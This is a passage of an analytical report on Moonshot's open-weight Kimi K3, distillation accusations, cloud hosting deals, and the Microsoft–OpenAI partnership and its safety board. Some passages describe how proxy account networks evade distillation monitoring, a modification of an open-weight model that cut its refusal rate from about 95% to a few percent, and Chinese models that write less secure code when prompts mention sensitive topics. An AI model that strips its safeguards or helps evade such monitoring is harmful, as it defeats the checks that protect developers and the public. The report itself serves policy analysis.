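In mid-July 2026, about two weeks after Fable came back online, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Nobody can switch off downloaded copies of it. A White House official accused Moonshot of copying Fable to build K3. By late August, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over terms for hosting the model. All three also sell Claude, and they were meant to keep Moonshot from buying it because Anthropic does not allow sales to Chinese companies.

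### The accusation and the denial

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, according to HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, a copy of an AWS guide. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the world's largest open model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, found K3 comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, as the US-funded broadcaster VOA (2026) reported. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the technique is not illegal in itself, but Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using Claude to build a competitor. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with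 restricted Nvidia chips and had access to such chips in Thailand. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance, telling the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Anyone who downloads the weights can check that the architecture is new, but not where the training data came from. A developer can design a new architecture and still train it partly on another model's answers.

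Fable's release dates limit how much it could have contributed to K3. It was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access before it launched K3. That is enough time to collect answers for the last stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and work through tasks, but too short to have shaped the first stage, which takes months for a model of this size. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

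Better evidence probably existed, because Anthropic required records of all Fable traffic to be kept for 30 days. By the time Kratsios posted his accusation, the routine records from early June would have expired, but those from July should still have been available. Neither Anthropic nor the White House appears to have published account numbers or dates for the alleged copying of Fable.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run "industrial-scale" campaigns against American frontier models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The Next Web reported that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the six.

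### How barred companies reach Claude

Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country Anthropic does not serve. It argued that governments such as China's could compel these companies to share data, and that the companies could use foreign subsidiaries to access Claude and distil it.

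The ban is a contract term rather than a US law. It binds a host's customers because they must follow the developer's terms as well as the host's. AWS's scans of Bedrock traffic do little to help enforce it, because AWS cannot tell from a prompt who owns the company that sent it.

A Singapore games studio that is 60% owned by a Chinese group could open an AWS account with a Singapore address and get access to Claude immediately. AWS could discover the Chinese owner by asking for a shareholder register, but no US rule requires it to ask, because the Commerce Department never finalized the customer identification rule it proposed in 2024.

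Developers that want to distil a model can also hide by using other people's accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. Commercial proxy services ran networks of accounts and resold access to Claude. They spread the traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, and opened a new account whenever Anthropic banned an old one.

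These figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, the average account would have spent about $20 on output, too little for any host to notice on a bill. The content of the requests may not reveal the copying either, since a request to fix a spreadsheet formula yields useful training data but would not trigger a misuse classifier. A monitor has to find accounts that share payment details or network addresses, or that send suspiciously similar batches of questions.

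Google's rules for Fable resellers help only with resellers who disclose that they are resellers. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators of the campaigns with cloud providers. The providers do not appear to have published how they used those indicators, or how many accounts they closed because of Chinese ownership or distillation.

AWS no longer sends Fable traffic from Bedrock to Anthropic, so AWS has to recognise any distillation network that buys access to Fable through Bedrock. AWS earns money from every request, while Anthropic bears most of the commercial harm from distillation. Amazon still has some reason to care because it owns a stake in Anthropic.

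### Up to 30% of the revenue

In late August, three people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds (*China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*). The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides had not settled how to split the revenue, who would have access to which data, or how Moonshot could check the number of tokens sold. All three cloud companies declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond.

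K3's licence lets Moonshot ask for money even though it gives the weights away. Under a clause quoted by Willison (2026), a company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months. AWS alone takes in that much in about an hour. The clause exempts businesses that run K3 internally or build it into a feature of their own product, according to Sacra's company profile, *Moonshot AI*.

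None of the three hosts appears to have announced an agreement by the end of November. But Azure customers could already use K3 four weeks before Reuters reported the talks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for other businesses, supplies the computing and the software that runs K3. Microsoft supplies the login, billing and governance tools.

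Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, classes the service as a "Non-Microsoft Product". It warns customers that their data will leave Microsoft's systems and that they are responsible for deciding whether this suits their compliance rules. By contrast, *Kimi K2 Thinking Now in Microsoft Foundry* (Savage, 2025) introduced the earlier model as "direct from Azure", the label Microsoft uses for models it hosts and sells itself. The new licence may explain the change, or Microsoft may have wanted to distance itself from a politically awkward supplier.

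Chinese models are common on all three platforms:

| Platform | Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Kimi K3 through Fireworks; Microsoft added Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS added models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba in February 2026 |
| Vertex AI | Google added DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models in 2025 |

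AWS added the Bedrock models in a single batch of six, listed in its *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). In June, before K3 came out, AWS's *Moonshot AI* listed Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. For K3, AWS published instructions for customers to run the model themselves on rented machines. This lets AWS earn money from K3 without operating it as a service, and a customer using the model internally needs no separate agreement with Moonshot.

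### Threats of sanctions

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 21 July that sanctions and a place on the Entity List were possible responses to theft through distillation. On 18 November, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, reported that US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

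The administration had held back before. In June a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration delayed to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). That same month, it acted much faster against Anthropic.

The effect on American hosts would depend on the penalty. The Entity List restricts exports to a firm, so adding Moonshot would not by itself stop hosts from running weights it has published. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet AWS added two of Zhipu's GLM models to Bedrock a year later. Full Treasury sanctions would block payments, so a host with a revenue-sharing deal would have to stop paying Moonshot and then either drop K3 or run it in breach of the licence.

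### What a host would gain and risk

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and most of the other sellers Willison checked charged the same. A customer that sends a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million back would pay $6,000, compared with $1,750 at the prices Microsoft listed for Kimi K2.6 and $3,200 with Grok 4.6. If Moonshot got its 30% of the $6,000, the host would pass on $1,800 and keep $4,200 to cover its chips and profit.

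Hosting K3 would also give a cloud platform a fuller catalogue, which is why Microsoft and Amazon added Grok. In Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, argued that K3 would help clouds retain business customers and keep their servers busy. His commercial point is plausible because clouds earn nothing from idle chips, though Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and presents the talks as a defeat for Washington.

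The host could use its contract with Moonshot to control the risk from access to data. Moonshot needs to know how many tokens customers used to calculate its share, but it doesn't need to see what they wrote. From a list of customers and their usage, however, a Chinese company would learn which American businesses depend on its model. Microsoft's standard terms would let it share that list, so a deal with Moonshot would need stricter terms. An independent auditor could check the totals without giving Moonshot any customer names.

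The host would also be promoting a model that the White House says Moonshot copied from one of the host's own suppliers. Anthropic could object, with some leverage, because the hosts want its next model. But it would be hard to justify making them choose between its models and K3, since all three hosts already sell OpenAI's models and the evidence that K3 contains anything taken from Fable has not been published.

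Buying K3 from an American host may be safer than using Moonshot's own service. A host can keep customers' text in the US, scan it for misuse and suspend accounts. It could also test the model and publish the results, as Microsoft did for several versions of Grok. If all the large American clouds refused K3, they would give up these controls while the weights remained available to everyone.

### What it takes to run 2.8 trillion parameters

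How much a refusal would achieve depends on the size of the model. Each parameter is a number that the machine must hold in memory. Developers often compress these numbers to 4 bits, or half a byte, so the calculation is:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × 0.5 bytes

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | Smallest practical hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | A good laptop |
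| 30 billion | 15 gigabytes | One gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes |
| 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | One data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 gigabytes | A server with eight chips of 288 gigabytes each |

Five of the largest chips could barely hold K3's weights, and the machine also needs memory for the text it is processing. For each token, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need a different 16, so all 896 have to stay in memory.

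At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, renting the eight-chip server would cost about $29,000 a month. The customer in the earlier example pays $6,000 a month for the same model by the token, so running its own copy would save money only if it used K3 at least five times as much. It would also need engineers who can run such a system. Most businesses will therefore want someone else to run K3, as analysts told Reuters.

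Customers can get K3 without going through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Databricks, an American data company, hosts it in the US and plans to add other regions. Seven providers were selling it through the marketplace OpenRouter when the weights came out. Moonshot runs its own service and has signed agreements with some smaller clouds. If the three hyperscalers refused to host K3, a company that buys only from an approved cloud would have trouble getting it, but a start-up could get it elsewhere within an hour.

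The US government could pressure the smaller hosts too. They need advanced chips, and many rent them from the hyperscalers. The hyperscalers could in principle refuse to rent chips to anyone who runs K3, but they would have trouble telling who does. Hosts outside American control could still offer K3.

Smaller models don't need a cloud host. A company can run a 30-billion-parameter model on its own desktop computer, which leaves no account to suspend or traffic to scan. Such models are much weaker than K3 or Fable, but each generation of them can do more than the last.

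Safeguards do not last on open-weight models either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a September assessment in which an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The developer judged it comparable in this respect to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, modifying Zhipu's model cut the share of dangerous requests it refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. A host can add its own filter to the original model, but it has no influence over someone running the modified version on private machines.

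### The House chairmen's report

The committee published that account on 20 November in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China. The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They compared the spread of these models to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

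They studied three companies. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one of Moonshot's earlier models.

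The chairmen found such use hard to track because a company can download a model's weights without dealing with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Over one year, Chinese models nonetheless accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download the same model many times and another may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines.

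Their 12 recommendations include:

- a national effort to build American open-weight models
- a standard for tracing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and in high-risk parts of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models

None of the proposals in the press coverage would generally ban Chinese models or order hosts to delist them. The chairmen said US developers had yet to match the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. If they are right, removing those models from American clouds would leave businesses without an equivalent replacement.

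The companies' basic argument for using Chinese models is cost. An April letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, as calling Qwen "fast and cheap". Airbnb later said that most of its AI runs on American models and that it uses Chinese ones only through approved US service providers. The chairmen accept that running the models in the US greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. However, US hosting does not address flaws in the model itself. Researchers cited in the report found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

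It is less clear that these companies are becoming dependent than the comparison with Huawei suggests. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A telecoms company cannot replace its radio masts that quickly. However, newer licences such as K3's give Chinese developers a way to charge some large users later. A company can keep using an old version on its existing terms, but it will want to upgrade when the next version comes out.

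Some users also see downloaded weights as protection from suppliers and governments. The Chinese commentator Wang (2026), in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, argues that American companies turned to Chinese models partly because the Fable shutdown showed how suddenly they could lose a hosted one. The dates only partly support this. The legal AI company Harvey released a model based on K3 in August, after the shutdown, but Anysphere released Composer 2 in March, three months before it. Global Times, citing US media, reported that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged the government not to cut off Chinese open models.

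By November, the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support. Hosts could help verify these disclosures because they know which customers pay for Qwen or Kimi on their platforms, but they could not do so for a company running its own copy.

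Composer 2 shows how easily a disclosure rule could fail. Anysphere did not mention Moonshot when it released the model, but an outside developer worked out the connection. Wang reports that the developer found a model name beginning with "kimi" in the tool's data traffic, and that Anysphere had obtained the underlying model through Fireworks. A defence contractor using Cursor that month could have certified in good faith that it used no Chinese AI. Fireworks, as the host, could have identified the base model, but it had no direct relationship with the contractor.

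## Microsoft and OpenAI: from exclusive host to one of several

Moonshot can offer Kimi K3 to any cloud that accepts its terms. For years OpenAI could not do this with its models, because it had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to its technology. During that time, Microsoft was the host best placed to keep a frontier model from cloud customers on safety grounds. The two companies have since rewritten the contract, and Azure is now one of several clouds that sell OpenAI's models.

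### What Microsoft got for its money

In June 2019 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Google had pulled ahead in AI, and Scott warned that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to catch up quickly alone. GeekWire reports that he also wanted a customer whose demands would show what Microsoft needed to build in Azure. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and put in another $10 billion in 2023, bringing its commitments to $13 billion.

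Much of what outsiders know about these deals comes from a trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, had sued the company, its leaders and Microsoft, claiming they had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reports testimony by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that Microsoft supplied money and custom-built supercomputers. In return it received an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, payments for the use of Azure, a share of profits and a return on its investment.

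The exclusive licence shut out Amazon and Google, but OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology. If Microsoft had refused to offer a model on Azure, that alone would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing it in ChatGPT.

Microsoft also gained influence inside OpenAI, and this influence later attracted competition inquiries. Microsoft could place 20 of its employees there and take part in "major decisions" that affected its sales of the technology. At one point it had supplied 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit arm. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, acknowledged at the trial that the company had held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions. He said Microsoft had never rejected a request, but those requests concerned corporate deals, so they do not show how it would have treated an unsafe model.

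Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, and that it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". If Microsoft had refused to sell a new GPT model, it would have had no comparable model of its own to offer.

### A joint board to review new models

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, prepared for the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, describes the process. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. When a model reached one, their teams compiled a record of its risks, the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added. The board examined this record before the model's first release or its later use in products. Microsoft then did its own review of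 the model as part of a finished product, where it could add further safeguards.

Microsoft disclosed that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. It did not disclose the outcomes of those reviews, who sat on the board, or what happened when the two companies disagreed. If each company had a veto, Microsoft could have blocked a release on safety grounds through a procedure OpenAI had already agreed to, but if neither had one, the board could only advise.

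Microsoft itself reportedly bypassed the board at least once. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article based on a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a GPT-4 test that Microsoft ran in India without the board's approval. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit about the test, although they were supposed to oversee him.

In early 2023, Microsoft had described its Indian tests differently. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* quoted a spokesperson as saying the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That statement describes only how the tests began, so it doesn't rule out that Microsoft later switched them to GPT-4.

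If Hagey's account is right, Microsoft skipped a check that it had helped design. A host that sells many developers' models can be more cautious than any one of those developers because it doesn't need a particular model to succeed. But Microsoft was building its own chatbot, Bing Chat, on GPT-4, so it had a developer's reasons to hurry.

OpenAI's directors also were not reliably told what the joint board had decided. In winter 2022 Altman told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. This is some evidence that the joint board did not simply approve every proposal, but it does not show whether Microsoft's members or OpenAI's had objected, or whether the other two enhancements were released anyway.

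Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified at the trial that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Harrison Dupré calls that board "internal", so it may not have been the joint one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer separately accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none. The jury never had to decide whether that accusation was true.

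A review board of this kind works only if the companies submit their models to it. The nonprofit's directors were the natural people to check this, but they relied on Altman for information. Natasha McCauley, then a director, testified that they "had real doubts" about what he told them.

### How a job offer undid a dismissal

On 17 November 2023 the directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating conditions unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had defined AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people.

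By the next day, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and anyone who followed them. Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds said they would go. The directors reinstated Altman five days after the dismissal. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, voted to bring him back because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

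Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She thought it made the employees' threat to leave far more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. People who leave a laboratory normally have to leave their work behind, but OpenAI's staff could have moved to a company that already held a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the supercomputers it ran on.

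Nadella defended the offer as a way to limit the damage. He said the directors would not give him a clear reason for the dismissal, and he expected employees to leave whatever he did. He wanted to keep them from starting or joining a rival, and to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, according to Courthouse News. This account of his motives is plausible. Microsoft had $13 billion at stake and a duty to its shareholders, and nothing in the testimony suggests that Nadella set out to weaken safety oversight.

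The offer still weakened the nonprofit's authority. Dismissing the chief executive was its strongest sanction, and the directors had to reverse the dismissal within a week. Microsoft could bring this about just by being a well-equipped alternative employer, without needing a seat on OpenAI's board, a veto or any clause in the contract.

Microsoft then had a say in who replaced the directors. Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella for his views on candidates. He objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. Nadella stressed that OpenAI could have ignored his advice, and OpenAI's current chairman testified that the outgoing board technically made the appointments.

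Nadella mostly proposed business leaders for OpenAI's board. "I didn't think the challenge was safety," he told the court. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI broke up two of its safety teams in 2024, including hers. The testimony does not link those decisions to Microsoft, but by then the directors who had tried hardest to hold Altman to account had left.

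### What AGI meant in the contract

OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft included one strong protection, a clause that gave Microsoft no rights to technology developed after AGI and let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI. In principle, the nonprofit could have used this clause to keep its most dangerous models away from a commercial partner. The clause also gave OpenAI a way out of an expensive contract, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

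On 28 October 2025, the companies replaced the clause. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of its restructured for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and extend to models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

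The announcement does not define those guardrails or identify who decides whether they are appropriate. They could be anything from a joint review before each release to a general promise to act responsibly, so outsiders cannot use the published wording to judge whether Microsoft has complied.

The companies were more precise about how to check a claim of AGI. OpenAI would declare that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. Verification would end three commercial arrangements:

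- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models
- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise end in 2030

OpenAI therefore had reasons to declare AGI early and Microsoft had reasons to dispute it, so a neutral panel was a sensible way to settle the matter. However, the panel would judge only whether AGI existed, not whether anyone should release it. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts or what evidence they would see. A verified declaration would also have opened OpenAI's API to other clouds just as its models became most powerful, whereas a regulator designing the contract for safety would more likely have limited which clouds could offer the API at that point.

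Another term, which resembles a safety rule, limited the computing power for Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared. The limits were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would not have constrained Microsoft's next model.

The October agreement also created the first large exceptions to Azure's exclusivity. OpenAI could sell its API to US national security customers on any cloud, so Microsoft lost the ability to withhold the API from the military before it lost that ability for other customers. OpenAI could also sell its other products on any cloud.

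### Amazon's $50 billion and the end of exclusivity

Four months later, on 27 February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The other $35 billion depended on conditions that the companies did not publish. According to GeekWire's analysis of related documents, summarised in *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, a stock market listing before 2029 would also release the money. If the cloud partnership ended, Amazon would no longer be committed to paying the $35 billion.

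Under the partnership, OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip (OpenAI, 2026). AWS became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's product for managing teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). The two companies would also build a service on Bedrock, called a "stateful runtime environment", that keeps track of what an agent has done so that the agent can continue a long job.

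This last product may have conflicted with the October agreement, which let OpenAI sell most products on any cloud but required API products it developed with another company to stay on Azure. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) presents the service as a way to run agents reliably. To a customer, though, software on AWS that sends work to OpenAI's models and gets answers back would look much like an API. Whether Amazon's deal broke Microsoft's contract could have depended on how the contract defined an API.

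Microsoft and OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusivity on 27 April, when both published the same new terms as *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026). The terms let OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud and made Microsoft's licence, which still runs through 2032, non-exclusive. AWS announced OpenAI's models on Bedrock the next day.

The companies gave flexibility and certainty as their reasons and did not mention Amazon. The sequence of events suggests that Amazon mattered, since $35 billion for OpenAI depended on a cloud partnership that Microsoft might have been able to contest, but Amazon was probably not the only reason. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with both AWS and Google Cloud and describes the amendment as Microsoft's official permission for OpenAI to offer everything everywhere.

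| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where cloud customers can get OpenAI's API | Azure | Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, with no rights after AGI | Exclusive until AGI; covers models and products through 2032, including after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, with verification by a panel | Not mentioned |
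| OpenAI's computing | Microsoft has first refusal | $250 billion more from Azure; no first refusal | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |

The April announcement also does not mention the safety guardrails for models developed after AGI. They may still be in the contract, which is far longer than the announcement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, capped at a total that The Information reported as $38 billion. AGI therefore matters much less commercially in the agreement, and OpenAI no longer has a financial reason to declare it early.

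Under the one privilege Microsoft kept, OpenAI's products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary ...", in Microsoft's words. Read literally, this exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support them. If Microsoft could run a new model but declined because the model had failed a safety test, OpenAI would still have to launch it first on Azure, and Microsoft could delay its release everywhere by refusing to accept it.

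That would be a remarkable power to create with the word "and", and it is probably a drafting accident. Foley paraphrases the exception as applying when Microsoft is "unable or unwilling", which would let OpenAI take the model straight to AWS. On either reading, the clause concerns technical capabilities, and the published terms do not provide for a refusal on safety grounds.

### One host or several

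An exclusive host appears to be the ideal enforcement point, because a regulator would have only one cloud company to persuade and a refused customer would have no other cloud to try. Suppose Microsoft had refused to sell a new model while it was the only host, and half of its customers for that model had bought it directly from OpenAI instead. OpenAI would have lost half of its cloud sales of the model. If one of three equally sized hosts refused, and two-thirds of its customers moved to another seller, OpenAI would lose only about 11%.

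But the refusal would cost Microsoft money. The Information reported that Microsoft's revenue connected with OpenAI exceeded $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, or about $10 billion a year. If a three-month delay to a new model reduced that revenue by a fifth during those months, Microsoft would lose about $500 million. If the same delay lowered OpenAI's value by 2%, Microsoft's $135 billion stake would lose $2.7 billion. The percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that the shareholding may discourage a refusal more than the lost sales do.

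A shareholder also has more to lose from a disaster. If a reckless release caused a catastrophe that halved OpenAI's value, Microsoft would lose far more than any delay would cost it. That should make Microsoft careful about obvious, immediate risks. The incentive is weaker for risks that look remote, because the cost of waiting is certain and Microsoft would bear it this quarter.

Ending exclusivity reduced Microsoft's power to hold OpenAI back, because OpenAI would sell a model Microsoft refused elsewhere, but it also made refusing easier for Microsoft. Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and Foundry now offers Claude and Grok alongside GPT. Microsoft could therefore leave out one OpenAI model and still have others to offer its customers.

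Each host can add its own conditions. Google, for example, keeps a fuller record than AWS of how customers use OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI could steer customers towards whichever host makes buying easiest, and customers who dislike monitoring can choose the host that monitors least. Many of the most valuable customers, such as banks, have legitimate reasons to prefer less monitoring, so competition between hosts is likely to reduce it even if nobody intends to help attackers.

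No published evidence shows OpenAI choosing a host for its leniency, and its commercial commitments give it stronger reasons for its choices. It must launch first on Azure and make $250 billion of purchases there, and it must maintain its partnership with AWS to receive the rest of Amazon's money. A developer that wants strict monitoring can also require it on every host, as Anthropic did with Fable. When several hosts offer a model, the developer therefore largely sets the minimum standard, so the hosts are a weak check on a careless developer.

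### What Microsoft has restricted

Microsoft has limited an OpenAI model for safety reasons in its own products. When it launched Bing Chat, it released the chatbot to a restricted group first, filtered the answers and capped exchanges per session, because the model's behaviour tended to drift in long conversations. These measures protected a product that carried Microsoft's name and changed what millions of people could do with GPT-4, but they did not restrict access to the model elsewhere.

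Keeping an OpenAI model off Azure would be a much bigger step. In the closest reported case, the Deployment Safety Board did not approve two of the three enhancements to GPT-4. Microsoft did not publish the results of the board's reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board ever delayed a model, whether OpenAI quietly changed models to satisfy it, or whether it simply approved every model.

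By contrast, Microsoft reportedly delayed the launch of Grok 4 and then published the model's unflattering test results. Grok's developer, xAI, was new to Microsoft's catalogue, whereas Microsoft had tied its whole AI strategy to OpenAI. Publishing the board's decisions, including the conditions it attached to each model, would let customers judge whether Microsoft holds both suppliers to the same standard.

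### Who answers when a model on Azure causes harm

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on a GPT model in Azure, and the assistant tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a drug. OpenAI trained and tested the model but cannot see the conversation. Microsoft ran the model, applied a content filter for things like violence and hate, and could have read the exchange only if its monitoring had flagged it. The pharmacy wrote the assistant's instructions and decided the assistant was fit to advise patients.

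Microsoft's 2023 document divides the safety work along similar lines. OpenAI develops the model, the joint board reviews it before release, and Microsoft checks the products it builds itself. That last check would have covered Bing Chat. The pharmacy's assistant is the pharmacy's own product, so the pharmacy is responsible for the equivalent check, though it may never have tested a language model before.

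The October and April announcements contain no terms on who investigates an injury, who tells the other company or who compensates the victim. Microsoft's general terms for models on its platform refer customers to the model's licence to find out what the developer is accountable for. The contracts may let one company recover its losses from another, but the patient is not a party to them. She could try to sue all three companies, but she would have to work out which one made the mistake from records she does not hold.

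The division of responsibility is likely to become harder to trace on Bedrock, because AWS and OpenAI are jointly building the service that stores an agent's progress. If an agent deletes a hospital's records because it lost track of an instruction, OpenAI could blame the stored record and AWS could blame the model's reading of it. Monitoring would not necessarily help, since the requests might contain nothing that looks like misuse. Investigators would need the agent's full history, and the two companies would need to have agreed beforehand on who must keep it.

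Musk's lawsuit came closest to testing whether Microsoft should be held responsible for OpenAI's conduct, although it concerned a charity's money rather than an injury. Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust, and his lawyers argued that Microsoft's approval rights amounted to control. In May 2026 the jury found after two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI made it responsible for OpenAI's actions.

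## Amazon, Google and Anthropic: investors that sell and test the models

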